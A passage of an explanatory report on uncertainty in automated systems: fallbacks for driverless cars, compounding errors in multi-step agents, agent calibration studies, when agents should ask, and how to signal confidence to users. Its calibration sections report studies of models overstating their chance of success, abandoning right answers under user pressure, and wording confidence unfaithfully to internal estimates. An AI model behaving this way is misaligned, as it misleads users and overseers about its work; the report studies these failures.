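| Stop in place | Working brakes | The vehicle blocks others or gets hit from behind |
| Pull over | A free space and a safe way to reach it | The vehicle makes a mistake on the way |
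| Slow down | Time for a better look | The vehicle carries on into the hazard |
| Hand over | An available person who understands the situation | The person responds late or wrongly |

Stopping in place is the simplest option, but it may only move the danger to other people. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. On this view, if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, it should arguably be assigned a lower level of automation.

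Pulling over is often much safer than stopping in a live lane, which cost £500 on average in the earlier motorway example. If moving to the hard shoulder is only a tenth as likely to lead to a collision, declining to drive over the object costs £50, and the confidence the car needs before driving over it rises from 50% to 95%. But a fallback should not depend on the part that caused the problem. If the car is unsure because a side camera has failed, changing lanes may be more dangerous than stopping.

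A car that halves its speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter and gives its sensors more time to observe the object. Slowing down helps if a closer look is likely to resolve the uncertainty, but it is not enough if the car then drives on regardless, as the Waymo car did on the flooded road. On a fast road, a slow car is also a hazard to the traffic behind it.

An automated car can hand a problem over to a passenger, a remote operator or staff sent to the vehicle. A passenger who has been reading needs time to understand the traffic before taking the wheel, and a remote driver needs a good connection for as long as the car is moving. In its letter to Markey, Tesla said its remote operators can take control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo said its staff can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road, but had never done so outside training. Motional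 said it may send staff to the vehicle if nobody can solve the problem remotely.

In San Francisco, some of this work fell to first responders, who had not agreed to do it. Waymo knew of two cases in which they moved its cars during the power cut, while SFMTA found at least four in which they moved driverless cars. At the city hearing, Waymo and city officials agreed that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles.

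The designer also has to decide what triggers the fallback. Interiano wrote that Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant fails to respond for any reason. According to Waymo's letter, its cars pull over when they can't maintain a stable connection. In a backlog, the connection works but the answer is late. A time limit on waiting would cover both a lost connection and a backlog. With the figures given earlier, the delivery robot should take another street as soon as it expects to wait more than another 15 seconds, however long it has already waited.

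Fallbacks can also run out when many vehicles need them at once, because a street may have room for one car to pull over but not for twenty. Smith noticed that some of the stranded Waymo cars were blocking others, so someone had to work out which to move first. This is hard if the company's software treats each car separately. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

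Software agents need fallbacks too, and stopping isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database may leave some records in both places and others in neither. The designer could have the agent undo its changes, finish the current batch or hand over to an engineer with a list of what it has done. The agent should ask before taking any step it can't undo, while waiting for an answer would still do little harm.

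## Deciding over many steps

A software agent may take a hundred steps before anyone sees the result. Even if it gives an accurate confidence figure for each step, the user can't calculate the whole job's chance of success from those figures alone, because that also depends on how the errors are related.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, and a single error ruins it. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

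0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If all the errors share one cause, such as an expired password that would block every step, the steps succeed or fail together and the whole job has a 99% chance of success. If instead exactly one step fails in every run, and each step is equally likely to be the one, the job never succeeds even though each step still succeeds 99% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also shows by counterexample that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the whole run.

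Multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Small errors also matter. If an agent states 99.9% for every step when the truth is 99%, it is off by less than one percentage point each time, but over 100 steps the product is 90% instead of 37%.

Safeguards can also look better than they are when errors tend to occur together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that multiplying probabilities as if such errors were independent underestimates the reliability of a series of steps but overestimates the benefit of backups. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors will get past both. But nearly 10% may get past both if the checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

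Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need to do it. Doubling the length would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

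*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish whether an agent's failure rate changes within a task. Suppose steps succeed 99.9% of the time in half of all tasks and 98.1% of the time in the other half. Average success falls from 53% at 100 steps to 42% at 200. If every step in every task had the same failure rate, success at 200 steps would be 28%, the square of 53%. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, even though the curve makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it proceeds.

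A step can also become harder when it is part of a longer task. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same first steps when the model was asked for only those steps and when it was asked for twice as many. Accuracy was lower in the longer task every time. This seems to be largely because the longer task's prompt contained longer lists.

By contrast, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found that chains of 20 subtasks succeeded 33 percentage points more often than predicted by multiplying the subtask success rates. They tested 19 models on requests to simulated online services. But multiplying 20 success rates was too strict a comparison, because the agents didn't always have to complete all 20 subtasks. Half of the successful runs in the main comparison used 14 calls or fewer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats the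 assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline but not an established law. Developers who need the success rate of a long job should measure it on complete runs of similar length.

### Checking and undoing

The 37% figure applies when every error is final. Suppose instead that the agent checks each step, catches 90% of its errors, and undoes and repeats any step that fails the check. If the check never rejects a good step, about 0.1% of steps will contain an undetected error, and the job will succeed about 90% of the time. If the check catches only half of the errors, because the model overlooks its own mistakes, the job will succeed about 60% of the time.

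Checking once every ten steps would also give about 90% if the check caught 90% of faulty batches, but the agent would have to repeat ten steps each time it found an error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also notes that repeated failures can use up an agent's allowance of actions or corrupt its work before it detects the problem. The agent has to check before taking a step that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

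Agents respond better to errors they can see. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival environment, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but often left out steps when no error message prompted them. A designer can make omissions visible with a count, such as "2,950 of 3,000 files processed".

After undoing a step on the disk, an agent may also need to remove the failed attempt from the text that the model reads, because errors left there may lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual review of failures on three agent tests and estimates that between 20% and 48% of them resembled cases in which earlier errors led to later ones.

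### Four kinds of doubt

Quartey's robotics thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), separates three questions: whether a robot understood the request, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture still matches the world. An agent can also be unsure whether its plan would work even if every step succeeded. These doubts call for different responses, so a single confidence figure, such as 70%, doesn't show what the agent should do next.

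| Doubt about | Response | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Ask a clarifying question | The user may not know, or may tire of questions |
| What the situation is | Observe | The situation may change afterwards |
| What an action will do | Try it in a way that can be undone | The trial may differ from the real case |
| Whether the plan can work | Choose a different plan | There may not be one |

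Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the old files" on a company's shared drive, and the agent finds 3,000 files that nobody has changed for two years. It should read the file names and logs before it asks the user any questions, because doing so is quick and changes nothing. It learns that 2,900 are temporary files that programs can recreate, and 100 are project reports.

The agent doesn't know whether deleted files on this drive can be recovered. It creates an empty file, deletes it and tries to restore it. The attempt fails, so deletion is permanent. The agent can still delete the temporary files, since losing them would do little harm.

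The agent estimates a 90% chance that the user wants the reports deleted. Deleting reports that the user needs would cost £1,000, and keeping unwanted ones would cost £5. Asking the user would take £1 worth of their time, and users give the wrong answer 2% of the time. The agent could also move the reports to a holding folder that empties after 30 days, and restoring them would cost £10.

| Action | Expected cost |
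|---|---|
| Delete the reports | 0.1 × £1,000 = £100 |
| Leave them | 0.9 × £5 = £4.50 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | £1 + 0.1 × 0.02 × £1,000 + 0.9 × 0.02 × £5 = £3.09 |
| Move them to the holding folder | 0.1 × £10 = £1 |

If somebody is certain to notice missing reports within 30 days, moving the reports is the cheapest option and the agent needn't ask. If there is a 5% chance that nobody does, the expected cost of moving them rises to about £6, and asking is better.

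The plan may still be wrong. Suppose the user wanted to make room for tonight's 200 GB backup, but the old files total only 40 GB. Deleting them all would not free enough space, and moving them to a holding folder on the same drive would free none. The agent should suggest something else, such as moving large videos to another disk. If it had asked what the clean-up was for, it would have found this out before doing any work.

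### Do agents know when they will fail?

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models of the time on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. After reading the finished code, the copies predicted much more success than there was:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
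|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Confidence usually fell during the work, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so it didn't help distinguish them.

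Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran ten models on 499 programming tasks and had each working agent estimate its own chance of success after every action. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues may have found a different trend because their tasks were harder or because they used a separate copy of the model as judge.

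In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of its contracts. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but they overestimated those chances. After seeing some of its attempts fail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made more money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. It would have gained more from better estimates than from a better rule for deciding which contracts to accept.

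An agent's confidence may become a useful predictor of success only near the end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open models on hard research questions that required web searches, with eight attempts per question. Halfway through, the models stated 77% confidence on average but eventually succeeded in only 31% of runs. At that point, none of the confidence measures had an average AUROC above 0.60 for predicting success (0.5 is chance), but by the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. Li and colleagues attribute much of this to agents switching to a different line of search, which meant their earlier confidence was about an approach they later abandoned.

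In these tests, restarting after a low final confidence produced more correct answers than pausing to rethink midway, for a similar number of steps. Restarting is easy when the agent has only read web pages. On command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes, confidence at the halfway point was more informative, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.78. An early warning is also more useful on these tasks, because an agent that has deleted files can't simply start again.

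It may help to ask agents separately how confident they are in what they see and in what they plan to do. In *Uncertainty in Action*, Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked for both as agents attempted 30 tasks in the video game Minecraft, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. Confidence in perception separated success from failure better than confidence in reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.71. GPT-4V's average calibration gap fell from 0.27 to 0.15 when it made a plan before stating its confidence. The study used few tasks and models that are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between the two kinds of confidence.

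Developers can also train an agent on how its attempts turned out. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for matching its stated confidence at each step to the eventual result. In simulated household tasks, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Its confidence would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to hand over a task than for deciding whether to try again.

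These tests need a simple baseline. In two of the three environments in Hathidara's tests on recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained model's confidence. Lin and colleagues also found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, so developers should report calibration at several points in a run.

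### Calibration over a conversation

A chatbot's confidence can also become less reliable after a user replies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions, then tried to talk it out of its answers. They measured confidence by output probabilities and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn. The error rose from 6% to 26%, from 7% to 22% and from 24% to 35% on the three question sets. In nearly a quarter of the conversations where confidence increased, the model had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

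Users are sometimes right, so a model should sometimes change its answer, but its confidence in the new answer should still be calibrated. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activity over several turns, which reduced the error on the second turn to between 2% and 6%. Developers who test only first answers would miss poor calibration in later ones, and an agent that asks questions will have to rely on its confidence after the user replies.

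### How often agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks the agent asked a question in 16.4% of turns and the user interrupted in 7.1%.

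Anthropic warns that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and the agent might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking earlier. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the data cover only one product.

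Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for problems.

### How many questions are worth asking

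Kirchhof and colleagues argue that agents should treat a vague request as the start of a conversation. An agent may not know which task the user has in mind, or it may know the task but lack a detail. More training data can't supply what only this user knows, so the agent should ask rather than just report how confident it is. They add that this would most help inexperienced users, who may not know which details to give.

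The evidence they cite about models' abilities is old. In one earlier study, the best model, a version of GPT-3.5, recognized ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People found only 53% of its follow-up questions helpful. Newer models are more capable, but they still often answer questions that call for a refusal or a request for clarification, as the UtilityBench results showed.

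Kirchhof and colleagues accept that developers don't need a new field of research to teach models when to ask questions in standard exchanges, such as filling in a customer-service form. Developers could train the models on records of past conversations. But a model that copies the usual pattern may ask for something the user has already provided.

The harder objection is the burden on the user. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can ask so many questions that the user loses interest. If it asks none, it can give a long, vague answer that covers every possibility, or fill the gaps with its own assumptions without saying so. They leave the right balance to future research, but a calculation shows what it depends on.

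Suppose a user leaves ten choices open. The agent has an independent 90% chance of guessing each one correctly, and any wrong guess means redoing the job for £50. A question costs £2 of the user's time and always settles one choice. If the agent guesses all ten, it has a 35% chance of getting everything right, and the expected cost is about £33. Asking one question raises that chance to 39%, which cuts the expected cost of redoing the job by £1.94, less than the £2 the question costs. As with the robot's two looks at the sheet, an agent that weighed each question separately would therefore never ask the first. Yet asking all ten costs £20 and removes the risk, saving about £13 compared with guessing.

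If each question cost £5 because it interrupted the user's other work, asking all ten would cost £50, and guessing would be better. But if all ten choices depended on one fact, such as whether a report was for customers or engineers, one question would settle them. The agent should therefore look for a common cause of its doubts before asking, and put any remaining questions in one message.

The agent also needs to ask fewer questions if it can undo its mistakes. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude, Anthropic judged 0.8% to be irreversible. If that is typical, an agent that asked for confirmation only before such actions would interrupt the user about once in 125 actions. It would still have to ask what a vague request is meant to achieve, because a user gains little from being able to undo a hundred steps that served the wrong aim.

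## Telling users how sure the system is

Whether a system acts, asks or stops, somebody usually needs to know how sure it is. If a delivery robot reports only that it is "60% confident" about an object in its path, the operator can't tell whether the figure refers to what the object is or to whether driving over it is safe. A useful signal shows what the system is unsure about, how unsure it is, why, and what the user can do about it.

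### One medical answer in four forms

Suppose a user tells a medical chatbot that one calf has been sore and swollen since yesterday, and asks what is wrong. Of 100 people who describe these symptoms, say 80 have a strained muscle, 15 have a blood clot and 5 have a skin infection. One in six of these people has recently had surgery, and those who have had it have a 50% chance of a clot, compared with 8% for everyone else. A clot can kill if it reaches the lungs, so a user with a high chance of one should go to hospital tonight, while the others can see a doctor tomorrow.

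| Form | Reply | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Muscle strain, 80%" | What else it could be |
| Hedging phrase | "It's probably a muscle strain" | How probable, and what else it could be |
| Set of possibilities | "A muscle strain, a blood clot or a skin infection" | Which is likely |
| Missing fact | "Probably a muscle strain, but a clot is much more likely after surgery. Have you had an operation recently?" | The size of the risk |

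Someone deciding whether to go to hospital needs to know how likely a clot is. The percentage doesn't show this, even though it looks the most precise. If a strain is 80% likely, the chance of a clot could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. The set does include a clot, but it would look the same if only one case in a thousand were a clot.

Only the question about surgery helps the user choose between tonight and tomorrow, because the answer changes the chance of a clot from 15% to either 50% or 8%. Asking works only if the user knows the missing fact. Otherwise the chatbot can name a test that would provide it: "About 15 in 100 people with these symptoms have a blood clot. I can't rule one out from a description, but a scan can."

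### Numbers and words

A word such as "likely" is quick to read and easy to say, but people disagree about what it means. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains that one person may regularly take it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Official scales differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three, on which "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO.

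The meaning of a word like "likely" also depends on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, people who use avalanche forecasts gave figures for "likely" that ranged from below 10% to 100%. Ten of 19 professional forecasters put it at 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. This may be because some forecasters regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high.

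Some of the best evidence on whether to express probability in words or numbers comes from medicine leaflets. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 120 patients taking statins. Patients estimated the chance of a side effect at 34.2% on average when it was described as "common", but at 8.1% when they saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the estimates were 18.0% and 2.1%.

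Printing the word beside the number doesn't solve the problem. In another trial reviewed by Yang and colleagues, of 339 people, adding a word raised the estimates for every side effect tested, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The order also matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which "unlikely (20% chance)" drew readers towards extreme outcomes and "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. A developer who wants both should therefore put the number first.

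People misread numbers too. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, patients often regard a 20% risk of a bone fracture as low or intermediate, and doctors reason much better about test results when they see counts of people instead of percentages. Unlike "15%", a count such as "15 in 100 people with these symptoms" also states which group the figure describes.

Language models may also use a word differently from their readers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, such as "possible". The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but they put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% in earlier studies of people. The human average is misleading, because people tend to put "possible" near either 0% or 50%.

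Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried to estimate a model's confidence from its hedges. They collected the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions and applied them to the models' answers. The resulting scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight tests, but on one set of mathematics problems GPT-4o's hedges did worse than chance. The researchers then learned a number for each expression from how often the model was right when using it. With these numbers, a developer can judge how reliable the model's "probably" is, but readers will still interpret the word in their own way.

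Words remain useful for what a number can't express. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) point out in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* that language can indicate whether the doubt comes from the model's limitations or from the question itself. A good signal can therefore give the amount of doubt as a number and explain its source in words.

### One score or several

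A system may be more sure of some parts of a long answer than others. Suppose a chatbot makes five claims about a medicine, and is 99% sure of four but only 60% sure of the fifth, the maximum dose. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 58%, while the average confidence is about 91%. A developer could present either figure as the confidence of the whole answer, but neither would show the reader that the dose is the claim to check.

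Marking single claims solves this but takes more work. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a language model to split each response into claims and compare every claim with several other responses to the same question. Marking every sentence would also make a response tiring to read. Developers could mark only the claims whose confidence falls below a threshold, and set that threshold higher for a drug's dose than for the year it came onto the market. They would then have to explain what an unmarked claim means, because readers may assume that someone has verified it.

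### Signals from a driverless car

Designers of cars and robots have tried showing how sure the system is through colours, lights, short texts and movement, because a pedestrian about to cross the road can't read a paragraph first. Some robots pause, slow down or pull back an arm to show hesitation.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, compared text with movement in virtual reality. Their 26 participants, aged 18 to 34, stood at night beside a two-lane street without a crossing and had to reach a bus stop on the other side. A driverless car approached, stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. It always stopped, but the participants didn't know this in advance. Each of them met four versions of the car:

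| Signal | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Display on the front | "Pedestrian Detected", 90% | "Pedestrian Detected", 20% |
| Movement | Slows to 4 m/s, speeds up to 6 m/s, then stops | Slows to 2 m/s, speeds up to 7 m/s, then stops |

Participants found the display easier to notice and more intuitive than the movement. They also felt safer and trusted the car more when it used the display, and when it signalled high confidence. Nineteen preferred the display and seven the movement.

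The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number, because the car braked smoothly whenever it used the display. Luo and colleagues suggest that the smooth braking may be why the car seemed more confident with the display, even at 20%, than when it signalled by movement. Since the car stopped every time, the study can't show whether the signals would keep people out of the path of a car that didn't stop. The sample was also small and consisted mostly of students and young professionals.

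The interviews are more useful to a designer than the ratings. Seven participants thought the percentage showed the car's confidence and six thought it showed how accurately the car had detected them, but four thought it was the battery level. Seven recognised the uneven braking as uncertainty or hesitation, while three thought it was a system error and three thought the car was changing its mind. Pedestrians judge what a car will do partly by how it moves, so speeding up to signal uncertainty may make them think the car isn't going to stop.

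Even someone who understood that "20%" meant confidence would have had trouble using it, because it could refer to whether the car had seen a person or whether it would give way. The green crossing signalled the pedestrian to walk in either case. One participant said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, but another felt unsafe even at 95%. A third only wanted to know whether it was all right to cross.

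That participant has a point, because a pedestrian has only a second or two to decide whether to cross. The designer should therefore set the confidence threshold in advance and have the car show the result. Luo and colleagues mention a similar earlier design, which projects a green crossing if the car is confident that it is safe to cross and a red one if pedestrians should take care. Colour-blind people may not be able to tell the two apart, so the crossings should also differ in shape or include a word.

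Giving users a confidence number may also matter less when little is at stake. Luo and colleagues cite a study of delivery robots in which displaying confidence made the robots more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

### Why faults and doubts should look different

The participants who took hesitation for a system error confused two problems that need different responses. An operator should look at an object the robot is unsure about, but should take the robot off the street if it has a fault, such as the loose camera cable. A fault can also make the confidence figure meaningless, so the system should replace the percentage with a warning instead of just lowering it.

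Suppose the robots show the operator the same amber light for doubts and faults, and the fleet has 200 doubts for every fault. When the light comes on, the chance of a fault is about 0.5%, so it is reasonable for the operator to glance at the picture and press "continue". But the robot with the loose cable is sending an old picture of empty pavement, so the operator will press "continue" for that robot too.

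Users can also make the opposite mistake and treat every sign of uncertainty as a fault. Shopkeepers who see the amber light ten times a day may conclude that the robots keep breaking down, when the robots are actually being cautious. If the shopkeepers complain, the company has a reason to make its robots hide their uncertainty.

Messages about doubts and messages about faults should differ in more than colour. The system can express a doubt as a question, such as "Unfamiliar object, 60% likely to be harmless. Drive on?" It needs to report a fault as a statement, with no button for continuing, such as "Camera fault. Robot stopped. Technician needed."

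### Do the words match the system's confidence?

A clear signal can still misrepresent the system's own estimate. Researchers call a model's wording faithful if it sounds as sure as the model is internally. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, score each step of a model's reasoning by

F = 1 − |D − C|

where C is the model's internal confidence and D is its decisiveness, or how sure the wording sounds, both from 0 to 1. If a model is 50% confident and its wording sounds 90% sure, F is 0.6.

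Calibration is how well confidence matches how often the answers are right, while faithfulness is how well a model's words match its internal confidence. A model that is 95% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so firmly, is faithful but wrong. Another model might be internally 90% sure of every answer but right only 60% of the time. If its developers made it say it was 60% sure each time, its statements would be calibrated but not faithful.

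Users need the stated confidence to be calibrated, while faithfulness mainly helps engineers find out whether to repair the signal or the estimate.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 for faithfulness. The usual overall score gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1, so a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5.

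In June 2026, Gani and colleagues published tests of seven reasoning models on difficult questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They estimated each model's internal confidence in three ways: from its internal activity, from its token probabilities, and from how often ten new continuations agreed with each step. Another language model rated how decisive the wording sounded, and on short texts its ratings agreed closely with people's (a correlation of 0.88).

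The faithfulness scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.78. They aren't comparable with the scores of 0.5 to 0.7, because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the confidence levels that each model used. A model whose confidence ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 could score 0.75 just by always sounding certain.

Training a model to reason at length made its wording less faithful. The figures below are for graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated from the model's activity:

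| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| The same, after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| The same, after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

After the training, the models questioned and corrected themselves more often, but their internal confidence did not fall. A user who took this behavior for real doubt would be misled. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful raised the reasoning models' accuracy but barely changed their faithfulness.

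It isn't clear, however, which internal measure of confidence the system's wording should match. Across whole responses, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence from repeated continuations. The scores also cover the reasoning steps, although many users read only the final answer.

### Doubts that may not belong in a number

*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) argues that some professional doubts should not be expressed as numbers. Its main example is a patient who often visits the doctor with vague, changing complaints that might be a sign of domestic abuse. A program can give the probability of each illness, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about the patient's home life, whether asking could put the patient in danger, and what to write in the record.

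Delacroix and colleagues use the term "hermeneutic uncertainty" for cases where people can legitimately interpret the same situation in several ways. More data would not settle which interpretation is right, and values and professional norms change over time. They argue that a percentage directs a doctor's attention to one variable when the doctor needs to look more widely. They fear that if programs report only the uncertainty that can be put into numbers, professionals may lose the skill of noticing other kinds.

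The program would suggest that the doctor consider family circumstances and give the patient more time to talk. For teachers, a program that comments on essays could add a "contestability indicator" to distinguish comments on disputed cultural interpretations from those on technical writing problems. Professional communities would work out the categories and wording together. In the abuse example, doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on when and how the program should raise a concern, and revise the rules with experience. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) makes the related point that if a system answers without hedging, users may not realise there is anything left to interpret.

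The main objection is that doubt expressed without numbers is hard to check. A program that advised every doctor to consider family circumstances would never be wrong, and doctors would soon stop reading the advice. The evidence on words such as "likely" also suggests that doctors would disagree about how serious the concern was. Part of the doubt is also about a fact, whether somebody is abusing the patient, and a doctor may want to know if the chance is 2% or 40%.

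Delacroix and colleagues could reply that a 40% in the patient's record might do harm, for instance if the abuser saw it, and that no probability settles whether to ask. Those are good reasons to be careful about where the figure appears, but not to do without one. A program could estimate the chance of abuse, keep the figure out of the printed record, and let the doctor decide whether to ask. The proposal for professional communities also makes checking easier than it first seems, because once a group has written down when a concern should appear, somebody can count how often it appears needlessly and how often it fails to appear.

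### What developers and the law require

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asked them to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, using ordinary language by default and giving figures on request. OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Gani and colleagues did not test either company's models, so their results don't show how well these rules work.

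The EU's AI Act requires less for ordinary users. Under Article 50, which the European Commission says has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A chatbot can meet that duty without telling users how sure it is. The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the system is an AI, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act* (2026).

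The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that score exams, sort job applications or assess credit. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what providers of these systems must tell deployers, the organisations that use them. The instructions must give the expected level of accuracy, how the provider measured it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, they must also help the deployer interpret the output. A bank would therefore learn how accurate its credit-scoring program was in tests, but the article doesn't explicitly require the program to show a confidence figure for each applicant.

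These duties are not yet in force because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline last updated in October 2026).

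In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) argue that confidence estimates would help providers meet the Act's requirements on transparency, accuracy and human oversight, though the usual methods need more computation. Whether regulators come to expect such estimates may depend on the technical standards meant to spell out these requirements. By October 2026 only one of these standards had appeared, and it covers quality management.

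## Testing whether users rely on the signal as they should

A signal can be clear and honest without improving anyone's decisions, so deployers need to measure appropriate reliance, which means that users follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Asking users whether they trust the system doesn't measure this, because trust is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people can trust a system without checking its advice, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. The pedestrians that Luo and colleagues studied felt safer with a confident car, but the car always stopped, so the study didn't test their trust against a car that failed to stop.

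### Counting both kinds of mistake

In most of the experiments in the review, users answer a question alone, see the system's answer and then give a final answer. The first answer matters because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the user and the system agree from the start. A user whose final answer matches the system's wrong answer may have been misled by it, or may have made the same mistake alone.

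When the two disagree, researchers calculate two rates, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out:

relative AI reliance = right advice accepted / (right advice accepted + right advice rejected)

relative self-reliance = wrong advice rejected / (wrong advice rejected + wrong advice accepted)

The first covers cases where the user began with a wrong answer and the system was right, and the second covers the reverse.

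Suppose doctors judge whether 100 eye scans show a disease, seeing only the system's answer for each. They then judge 100 similar scans, this time seeing a confidence signal as well. They never change an answer that the system agrees with.

| Doctor's first answer | System's answer | Cases | Right in the end, no signal | Right in the end, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
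| Wrong | Right | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 74 | 74 |

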